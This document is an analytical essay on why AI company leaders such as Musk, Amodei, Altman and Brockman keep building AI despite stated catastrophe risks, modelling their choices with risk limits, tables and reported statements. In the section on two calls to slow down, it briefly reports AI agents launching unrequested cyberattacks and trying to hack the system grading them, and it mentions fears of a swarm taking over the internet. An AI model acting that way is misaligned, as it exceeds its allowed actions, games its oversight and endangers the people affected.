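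Someone who builds for that reason should also respond to medical news. If ordinary medicine began to slow ageing, they would lose fewer years by stopping, so they should become more willing to wait. A builder who mainly wanted to beat a rival would not have this reason to slow down.

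## Elon Musk: building while saying he wants to see the outcome

Besides wealth or a longer life, a builder may want to witness the arrival of superintelligence. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said he would like to be alive to see it even if the result is bad for humanity. He had been warning about AI for nine years when he founded the AI company xAI.

### The record since 2014

In a 2014 speech at MIT, Musk said that people working on AI were "summoning the demon". He added that the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, but it never works out (Pastis 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*). In 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and asked for regulation. Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon* reports that he also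 gave $10 million to AI safety work.

Musk has funded and built AI as well as criticizing it. He invested early in DeepMind, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That July he launched xAI, whose stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

In October 2024, Musk told a conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, but that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". At the time, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*, 2024).

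In July 2025, while presenting Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, Musk asked aloud whether an intelligence far greater than our own would be bad or good for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity…*). He thought it would most likely be good, but he had somewhat reconciled himself to the other possibility, saying, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

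A year later, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he said that the risk was still "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side and enjoy the ride. In October 2026 he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI may still threaten human survival, but that no individual can halt the race and it is better to take part than to watch, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He also told Isaacson that he should have left his White House job and gone back to AI sooner, as Allen reports in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026). In December he repeated that the chance of runaway AI destroying humanity is not zero, according to Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

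### Curiosity

The remark may mean that Musk would value witnessing the arrival of superintelligence even if it ended in disaster. The decision rule has mostly given catastrophe a value of 0. Let C be the value of catastrophe to someone who would get something out of watching it. With no background risk, building is worth (1 − p)V + pC and stopping is worth S, so the limit becomes

p\* = (V − S)/(V − C).

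If S is 1, V is 1.2 and catastrophe is worth 0, the limit is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. If catastrophe is worth 0.3, the limit is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. A builder who put the risk at 20% would stop in the first case and continue in the second, with the same beliefs about AI.

This assumes that the 1.2 already includes any pleasure in watching things go well. Someone who wanted to see the event however it ended would add the value of watching to both outcomes, and the limit would then rise much faster.

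| Value of watching | Limit if added only to catastrophe | Limit if added to both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 58% |

A value of 0.3 is very high, because it makes watching the end of humanity worth nearly a third as much as living in the safe world. If the end came within days, few people could value watching it that much. But Musk spoke only of AI being bad for humanity, which might mean a world that people survive in but dislike. He would then have ordinary reasons to value living in that world above 0.

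Musk wished to be alive when superintelligence arrives, and he could watch Google or OpenAI build it. If a rival were certain to build it with the same odds, he would get the value of watching whether or not he built it himself. Curiosity gives him a reason to build only if superintelligence would otherwise come after his death or never, or if he wants to see it as one of its builders.

Some of his other statements suggest that he thinks this way. When The Economist's interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, he talked about the heat death of the universe. If everything ends in a thin grey soup, he said, then "it really is all about the journey". She objected that ten years is not very far off. Her objection is a good one, because even if the universe is certain to end in billions of years, people have a great deal to lose before then.

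However, at Davos in January 2026, Musk described his companies' overall goal as maximising the probability that civilisation has a great future (Rev transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF*). Someone with only that goal would give no weight to the experience of watching civilisation fail.

### Resignation

"Reconciled" can also describe someone who has stopped resisting. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." If he thinks catastrophe is about as likely whether or not he builds, he is in the same position as Yudkowsky and Soares's engineer, and even a small benefit justifies building, however high his estimate of the risk.

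Resignation explains why Musk might stop protesting, but not why he would raise billions of dollars, so he must also see some benefit in building. He told Isaacson that taking part was more meaningful than watching and might let him correct the technology's course. The meaning he finds in it is a private benefit, while the chance to correct the course is a reason to think p is lower than q. He also hasn't given up on reducing the risk in other ways, since he has proposed that rival labs test each other's models for a week or two before release.

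Musk's account of his career fits badly with the belief that one person can't change much. He told The Economist that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company, and that he seemed to have "really accelerated AI" without meaning to. He concluded that every course of action leads to acceleration. But if founding one lab sped up the field, founding another might too, in which case p could be higher than q.

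He also told The Economist that he sometimes thinks people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one. Resignation can't easily explain this, because a button that stopped everybody would also remove the danger from rivals. Suppose Musk puts the risk at 20%, sees no other danger and values catastrophe at 0. Not pressing the button then makes sense only if V is at least 1.25. If he puts the risk at 10%, V must be at least 1.11. He hedged the remark heavily, and two months later he, like Altman and Amodei, called for a slowdown.

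Musk's stated reason was that the most likely outcome is incredible abundance. That isn't enough by itself, because an 80% chance of abundance would make it the most likely outcome and still leave a 20% chance of a bad one.

### Talk

Musk made the remark on stage at a product launch, two years after he founded xAI, so it can't explain why he founded the company. It may not have guided any later decision either. He often jokes about the subject. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that when he was asked about fears of AI at a conference in September 2026, he replied, roughly, that we're all going to die anyway.

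In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an article based on the July interview, he also describes moving from "exhilaration to terror" about AI in a single day. A mood that changes so quickly is unlikely to determine investments that take years. The magazine adds that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

Still, he has talked for more than a year about enjoying or witnessing whatever comes, which suggests a settled attitude, even if it is also a good line for an audience. He could easily be curious about something he thinks he can't prevent, and also joke about it. Resignation is the best supported of these explanations because he has stated it plainly and repeatedly.

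### Why he went from warning to building

Musk's estimate of the risk may have fallen since his early warnings, but he gave no probability then to compare with the later 10% to 20%. Even the later figure is hard to track over time because other people keep repeating it for him. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%…* (2026) reports the senator's claim in September 2026, but The Economist's interviewer had already quoted the same odds from Musk's appearance on Cruz's podcast the year before. According to the summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the Economist interview, Musk maintained the 10% to 20% estimate. In the transcript itself, the interviewer brings up the figure and Musk answers only that the risk is not zero.

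Musk does seem more hopeful about what would happen if humans lost control of AI. In the 2014 speech, the disaster was losing control of the demon. He now thinks humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years, but he expects a curious, truth-seeking AI to help humanity flourish. He would presumably give a high figure for Tegmark's Compton constant, the chance of losing control, and a much lower one for extinction. This is some evidence that his estimate of the risk has fallen. But a person who had decided to build such an AI might also like to believe it would turn out well, and Musk has called himself "pathologically optimistic".

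There is less evidence that his appetite for risk has grown. The Economist's interviewer asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him, and he said yes. The answer is useful because founders rarely answer questions about their own lives with the odds fixed in advance. If death is worth 0 and staying at home is worth 1, agreeing to a 20% risk implies that a flight he survives is worth at least 1.25. But the interviewer didn't say where the rocket was going, and Musk immediately added a remark about not being able to do anything about it, which makes boarding sound less like a choice. His reply suggests a large appetite for risk, but there is no earlier answer to show whether it has grown.

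The best-supported explanation is that Musk changed his mind about what rivals would do, because he gives that reason himself. He told The Economist that he had long declined to take part in AI, then decided he could either be sad about its acceleration or "join the club". According to Blurred Culture, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy similarly says that Musk strongly opposed building superintelligence until he concluded that others would build it anyway.

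Musk's statements at the time were more mixed. Pastis quotes a CNBC interview from May 2023, two months before xAI launched, in which Musk worried that Microsoft might have more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised. He also called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off, which sounds at least as much like regret at missing out as like fear.

Worry about rivals, which Anthropic's leaders also give as a reason for building, motivated Musk long before xAI. In Huxiu's translation of a December 2026 interview with *Tablet* magazine, Musk recalls telling Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, that they had to make sure humans survived. Page called him a speciesist. Musk says he founded OpenAI in 2015 so that at least one leading lab would care about humanity's future. By 2023, OpenAI was one of his rivals.

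In August 2026, Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who came first if nobody could control the result. It could matter if the first builder chose values that the AI then kept, and Musk has said that people should try to give AI good values. But Landymore notes that Musk didn't argue that his company was the safer one. That would have been difficult to argue, because Hetzner reports that Grok was attacking Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler" the day before the Grok 4 launch. Musk may be wrong that the world is safer with his company in the race, but if he believes it, the belief can still explain why he builds.

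### Risking other people's lives

Someone who builds a dangerous AI out of curiosity risks everyone's life, not just their own as they would by boarding a dangerous rocket. Wanting to see what happens doesn't seem to justify that. Coxon accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with other people's lives, and the accusation applies to Musk too, as does Häggström's demand for the public's consent. Landymore calls Musk's outlook self-serving and thinks he is probably the last person anyone should trust with the technology's future.

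How much Musk's wish to see the outcome raises the limit depends on whose interests he counts. If he counted everyone's equally, his own enjoyment would be a tiny part of the total and the limit would stay at 17%. It would reach 22% only if he considered nobody but himself, or if everyone else would value seeing the outcome as much as he did. In the selfish case, he would be willing to expose eight billion people to an extra five percentage points of risk for something only he wanted to see.

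Calling Musk's curiosity about the outcome monstrous criticizes his values, but it doesn't show whether he puts the risk at 2% or at 20%.

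## Dario Amodei and Anthropic: cures, rivals and a decision to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller explanation than Musk does of his decision to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. These correspond to the background risk (q), the upside (V) and the risk estimate (p) in the decision rule. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say how high the risk would have to be.

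### What Amodei's 25% covers

At a Fortune conference in July 2023, an interviewer asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but put the risk of AI going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). In September 2025, another interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*).

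Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's answer covered a wider range of outcomes. His essays warn of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and AI that escapes human control. A lasting dictatorship or an engineered plague that killed a billion people would surely count as going really badly, and humanity would survive both. He didn't say how much of the 25% was the risk of extinction. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre result, so they were probably rough estimates.

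The wording affects what his conduct implies. Suppose the safe world is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and there is no background risk. If the whole 25% is extinction, building makes sense only if success is worth at least 1.33. If 5 percentage points are extinction and the other 20 are a world half as good as the safe one, success needs to be worth only 1.2.

We also can't conclude that Amodei's estimate rose between 2023 and 2025, because his two answers described different outcomes. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, posting as So8res, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares is a critic who was making a case against Anthropic, but if his account is right, Amodei was playing down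 the danger in the same month he called for the industry to slow down.

Amodei also dislikes treating the risk as a fixed number, as if building AI were like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks people's choices largely determine the danger, and that the right choices could make it very small. He could believe this and still put the risk at 25% if, for example, he expected a 5% risk if developers and governments take proper care and a 45% risk if they don't, and thought the two cases equally likely.

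Others doubt that careful work can make the risk very small so soon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that doing so would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to believe careful management can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

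### Cures

Amodei started out as a biologist. He joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

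In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and that human lifespans might double. He also hoped for advances in mental health, economic development and peace. In September 2026 he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

These hopes could justify a 25% risk even if Anthropic had no rivals. Charles Jones's figures imply that Amodei could be about as cautious as most people and still build AI, provided he really expects lifespans to double.

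Expecting large benefits from AI also makes safety more valuable. If success is worth V, each percentage point of risk reduces the expected value by 0.01V, so someone who expects twice as much from success should be willing to give up twice as much to remove a point of risk. Amodei describes his own position in much the same way. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei gets very angry when people call him a doomer, and that he feels obliged to warn about AI "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right."

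He also has a lot to gain personally. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Amodei's interest in curing disease is older than Anthropic, so it is easier to believe that he would want to build AI even without the money. But we can't tell from this how much the money adds to his motivation, and someone who has wanted AI to cure disease for so long may also be inclined to believe that it can be safe.

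### Would somebody else build it anyway?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. Someone who believes this has to compare the danger if their company stays in the race with the danger if it leaves, and both may be high.

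RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the AI and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then be making a bad bet if it alone stopped, even though a 20% chance of disaster is alarming.

Joining a race doesn't guarantee winning it, however, and a new competitor may change how the others behave. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of building the first superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it does and 30% if a rival does. The total risk is then ⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30%, or 25%, with Anthropic in the race and 30% without it. A builder who believed these numbers would stay in the race even if success were no better than the safe world, because stopping would add 5 percentage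 points of risk. The table also shows what happens if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful or more hurried.

| Effect on rivals | Risk if Anthropic is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total with Anthropic | Total without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| More careful | 15% | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| More hurried | 15% | 42% | 33% | 30% |

In the bottom row, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous although its own AI is still much safer than anyone else's.

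Two builders could also reach the same total for different reasons. Another commenter, Afterimage, expects that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic builds powerful AI first under his leadership. If Amodei put the risk at 1% for Anthropic's AI and 37% for a rival's, the total would again be 25%. His stated estimate therefore doesn't show how dangerous he thinks his own company's work is. Amodei denies ever saying that only he can build AI safely, and has called the accusation an "outrageous lie". He doesn't need to believe it, because the argument works even if Anthropic is only somewhat safer than its rivals, or makes them somewhat safer.

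He argues that it does make them safer, through a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it is ahead, which also speeds up the whole field.

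Mowshowitz agrees that the effect in the recruiting story is real, but replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. The independent evaluators METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is some evidence of Anthropic's speed, but much of it came from AI's help with the research, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

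### What if the leading company stopped?

The table treats the risk without Anthropic as fixed at 30%. But if the leading AI company shut down its research and said the technology was too dangerous, governments and rivals might respond. Suppose a shutdown had a chance x of leading to an enforced slowdown that cut the risk to 10%, and otherwise left it at 30%. The risk after a shutdown would then be (30 − 20x)%, which is below the 25% risk of carrying on if x is more than one in four.

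A company might be able to find out whether rivals would follow a pause without permanently giving up its place. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading lab stop its frontier training runs and move staff to alignment and products, then resume training if nobody follows. Suppose a failed attempt would shrink Anthropic's lead and raise the total risk from 25% to 26%. The attempt would then lower the expected risk if its chance of success were better than one in sixteen. This calculation ignores the harm from delaying cures, but it greatly weakens the argument that a lab should never try because rivals would probably carry on.

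Irving was responding to Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause, ideally one that includes governments and otherwise one among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants to leave room for those companies to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Irving thinks a "we will pause if you do" agreement may be no easier to get than a pause by one company, because companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence about each other. A company trying Irving's own plan would face some of the same ambiguity when deciding whether others had followed.

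Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, thinks Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as openly jingoistic plans to win the AI race, because people with either plan conclude that they are the good guys and so should build faster. If Buterin is right, a reluctant builder who is terrified of AI and an eager one who mainly wants to dominate it could run their companies the same way.

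Other critics put more weight on the duty not to do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holds that someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. A builder could accept every number in the table and still quit for that reason, so even a resignation or a shutdown might come from a moral rule against contributing to a disaster rather than from a high estimate of the risk.

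Amodei answers that Anthropic can influence others more by setting an example than by leaving, and that some steps require everyone to take part. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not others did the same. To limit the speed of AI progress, he wanted companies in democratic countries to act together, with government help, followed by an attempt at global coordination.

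There is some tension in this answer, because if Anthropic's example is strong enough to change how rivals test their models, it might also make some of them pause. Amodei could fairly reply that rivals copy good practices because these attract recruits and customers, whereas pausing would drive both away. No leading lab has tried a full shutdown, so both sides are guessing at the value of x.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to work out the company's plan from its conduct. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use its lead for alignment research before going further. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed but lists arguments for it, including that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and few other groups have a complete plan, and that the plan might be ideal if the risk from misaligned AI is negligible.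 The strategy can therefore appeal both to people who think the problem is very hard and to people who think the risk is negligible.

### Two calls to slow down

Anthropic's conduct changed during 2026, and outsiders can learn more from that change than from the fact that it kept building. In January, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he thought the industry had to slow down.

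Two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

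He had also changed his mind about how useful extra time would be. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei gave reasons to think that the danger was more pressing and reasons to think that waiting had become more useful. Either could explain the change. Suppose a builder used to put the risk at 10% and thought that a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, or 1 percentage point. If the builder's estimate rises to 25%, the same delay removes 2.5 points. If the estimate stays at 10% but a year's delay would now remove a quarter of the risk, it also removes 2.5 points. An outsider who saw only that the builder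 had started to favour a delay couldn't tell which belief had changed.

The September proposal would also have done relatively little harm to Anthropic's business, because its rivals would have slowed down too. Amodei presented this as a benefit, since developers could work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in the lead might like such a proposal even if it saw no danger.

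The announcement on 30 November, the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits, is better evidence because Anthropic acted alone. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files thieves would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

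As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models' capabilities, partly to work on alignment.

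Anthropic had also held back finished models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough, and limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

### How much did the delay cost?

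A delay is good evidence of worry only if the company gives something up by delaying, and outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic did. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was planning to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Moving 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

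Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pretraining delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

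Häggström gets a similarly small figure from a simpler calculation. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

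Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The company had been public for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise suggests investors didn't expect the delay to badly damage its business. The delay may even help the company if it wins the trust of customers or of the new Congress.

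These estimates measure different losses. If Anthropic lost six weeks of pretraining, it might lose its lead on one model while delaying dangerous AI by only a few days. It might also delay cures. If the end of all deaths were postponed by the full six weeks, about 7 million people would die who would otherwise have lived, based on Nick Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is about 0.09% of everyone alive, so someone who counted only the lives of present people would accept the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points.

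### What a delay reveals

A builder who waits for safety's sake must think that waiting reduces the risk enough to justify what is lost by waiting. That could be true at almost any level of risk. A builder who thinks six weeks of work will cut the risk from 2% to 1% has about as much reason to wait as one who thinks it will cut the risk from 25% to 24%. A builder who puts the risk at 60% but sees no way to reduce it has no reason to wait.

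To infer more, an observer would need to know how useful the builder thinks the wait will be and how much it will cost. Let w be the share of the risk that waiting removes, and k the share of the value of success that it sacrifices, whether through later cures, lost profits or a rival's gain. Building now is worth (1 − p)V. Building after the wait is worth (1 − (1 − w)p)(1 − k)V. Waiting is better if

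p > k/(w + k − wk).

V cancels out, so the observer doesn't need to know how much the builder hopes to gain overall. The table gives the lowest risk estimate at which waiting makes sense.

| Share of the risk removed by waiting | Waiting costs 0.1% of the value of success | Waiting costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

If Amodei thought six weeks would remove 4% of the risk at a cost of 1%, the delay would imply that he put the risk above 20%, close to the figure he gave in 2025. If he thought it would remove half the risk at a cost of 0.1%, the delay would be consistent with an estimate of 0.3%. He says the delay is costly, which suggests the right-hand column, while Lifland's estimate and the share price suggest the left. We don't know how much of the risk Amodei expects six weeks to remove.

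A delay sets a minimum on the builder's risk estimate, as spending on safety does, and the decision to keep building sets a maximum, so together they can give a range. Suppose a builder has a risk limit of 30% and thinks that waiting removes a tenth of the risk at a loss of 1%. If the builder waits and then builds, their estimate must have been above 9.2% before the wait and below 30% after it. An observer would need to know both the builder's risk limit and their views on safety research to work out this range.

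Amodei may also have meant the delay to influence other people. He hopes Anthropic's example will spread and is asking Congress for new laws. Even if six weeks of extra alignment work would achieve little by itself, he might still delay to show rivals and legislators that a company can withstand a delay. Any drop in risk from their response would then be part of w too, and it is even harder for an outsider to estimate than the effect of the research.

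The length of a delay is more informative than the fact that it happened. In Bostrom's timing model, a builder waits until further safety work is no longer worth the time. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic does postpone, he presumably thinks that waiting a few more weeks is also worthwhile. If pretraining begins on schedule, he may have concluded that the model is now safe enough to train, that more waiting would not help, or that a rival was about to overtake Anthropic.

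## Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI: one company, different views of the risk

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The New York Times in an interview on 18 November 2026 that he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". He said they differ over the risks and over how to prevent a loss of control. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), they discuss these differences and work toward a shared position.

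Altman described a disagreement with Brockman about the danger, though they both lead a company that keeps building. EconoTimes reports no figures and doesn't say which of them is more worried. They presumably see the same test results, so secret information is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If they differ about the size of the risk, an outsider who inferred a single risk estimate from OpenAI's conduct would be wrong about at least one of them.

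They may also disagree about which risks matter most. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covers a podcast in which Altman named two ways AI could go really wrong. In one, people cede control, on purpose or by accident, to systems far more capable than they are. In the other, one person, company or country becomes much too powerful.

A safeguard against losing control of AI can make a concentration of power more likely. Imagine two executives who both put the total risk at 15%. The first assigns 10% to losing control and 5% to a concentration of power, and the second assigns the reverse. Someone proposes that only one closely supervised company may run the most capable models. Both executives think this would halve the risk of losing control and raise the risk of concentrated power by half. The first executive's total would fall to 12.5% and the second's would rise to 17.5%, so they would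 disagree about the safeguard even though they started with the same total.

### The statement of 30 November

Twelve days after the interview, Altman and Brockman published a joint OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases, enabling new businesses and strengthening national security, including defence against cyberattacks. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

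In the decision rule, these benefits raise V, the value of success. National security may also belong in the background risk, q, if stopping would leave a country exposed to an enemy's AI. Competition is harder to place because Dario Amodei sees rivals mainly as a danger, while Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Someone who fears one dominant company more than a reckless one might think that rivals make the world safer.

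AI already provides all four benefits, so they are a weaker argument for superintelligence than they look. Suppose a world without AI is worth 1, a world that keeps today's AI and builds nothing smarter is worth 1.2, and success with superintelligence is worth 1.5. A company that stops now can keep the AI it has, so the risk limit is 1 − 1.2/1.5, or 20%. If stopping meant giving up AI altogether, the limit would be 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Altman and Brockman presumably see today's benefits as a sign of much larger ones, and those larger ones have to justify the extra risk.

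The statement also proposes that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which they could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the first test would be whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

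These are limits on capability, and they would become limits on risk only if people agreed how dangerous each level of capability is. Two executives could accept the same limit even if one thinks AI at that level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks the risk is 10%.

*People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement (Downes, 2026), calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh as an objection to limits that loosen. If a model carries a 10% risk with today's monitoring and a 4% risk with better monitoring, a builder with a fixed risk limit of 5% should refuse to build it now and agree once monitoring improves. But Downes has a point about this proposal, because it doesn't specify the initial limit, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI has exceeded it.

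### A ranking without a probability

In OpenAI's statement, Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build a kind that "surrenders" human control of the future. They add that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

The sentence means that a world without superintelligence would be better than one where people have lost control. It doesn't give the chance of losing control, which would be a risk estimate, or the highest acceptable chance, which would be a risk limit.

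Every builder in the next table could sign it. For all of them, S is 1 and there is no background risk. The limit is (V − S)/(V − C), as it was for Musk.

| Value of success (V) | Value if people lose control (C) | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 83% |

A commuter who would rather never drive again than die in a crash still drives to work. Altman and Brockman can likewise sincerely believe their sentence and keep building at a risk that would horrify most people, or stop at a risk most people would ignore.

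The sentence does exclude some views. Altman told the Times that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate handing control to AI. Someone who thought a world controlled by AI would be at least as good as one without superintelligence could not sign the sentence. If there were no background risk, that person would build superintelligence however likely a loss of control was. Altman and Brockman also consider it bad to lose control of an aligned AI. According to Faisal, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Musk, by contrast, expects to lose control and hopes the outcome will be good.

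A stricter reading is that they would accept no chance of losing control, a risk limit of zero. Altman's other remarks make that hard to believe. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous. They're also trying to win it* that he acknowledged in September that AI could escape human control. If he thinks OpenAI's work adds to this possibility, a limit of zero would require him to stop that work. The sentence might also apply only to deliberate surrender. A company could keep a promise never to hand over control on purpose, whatever it thought about the chance of losing it by accident.

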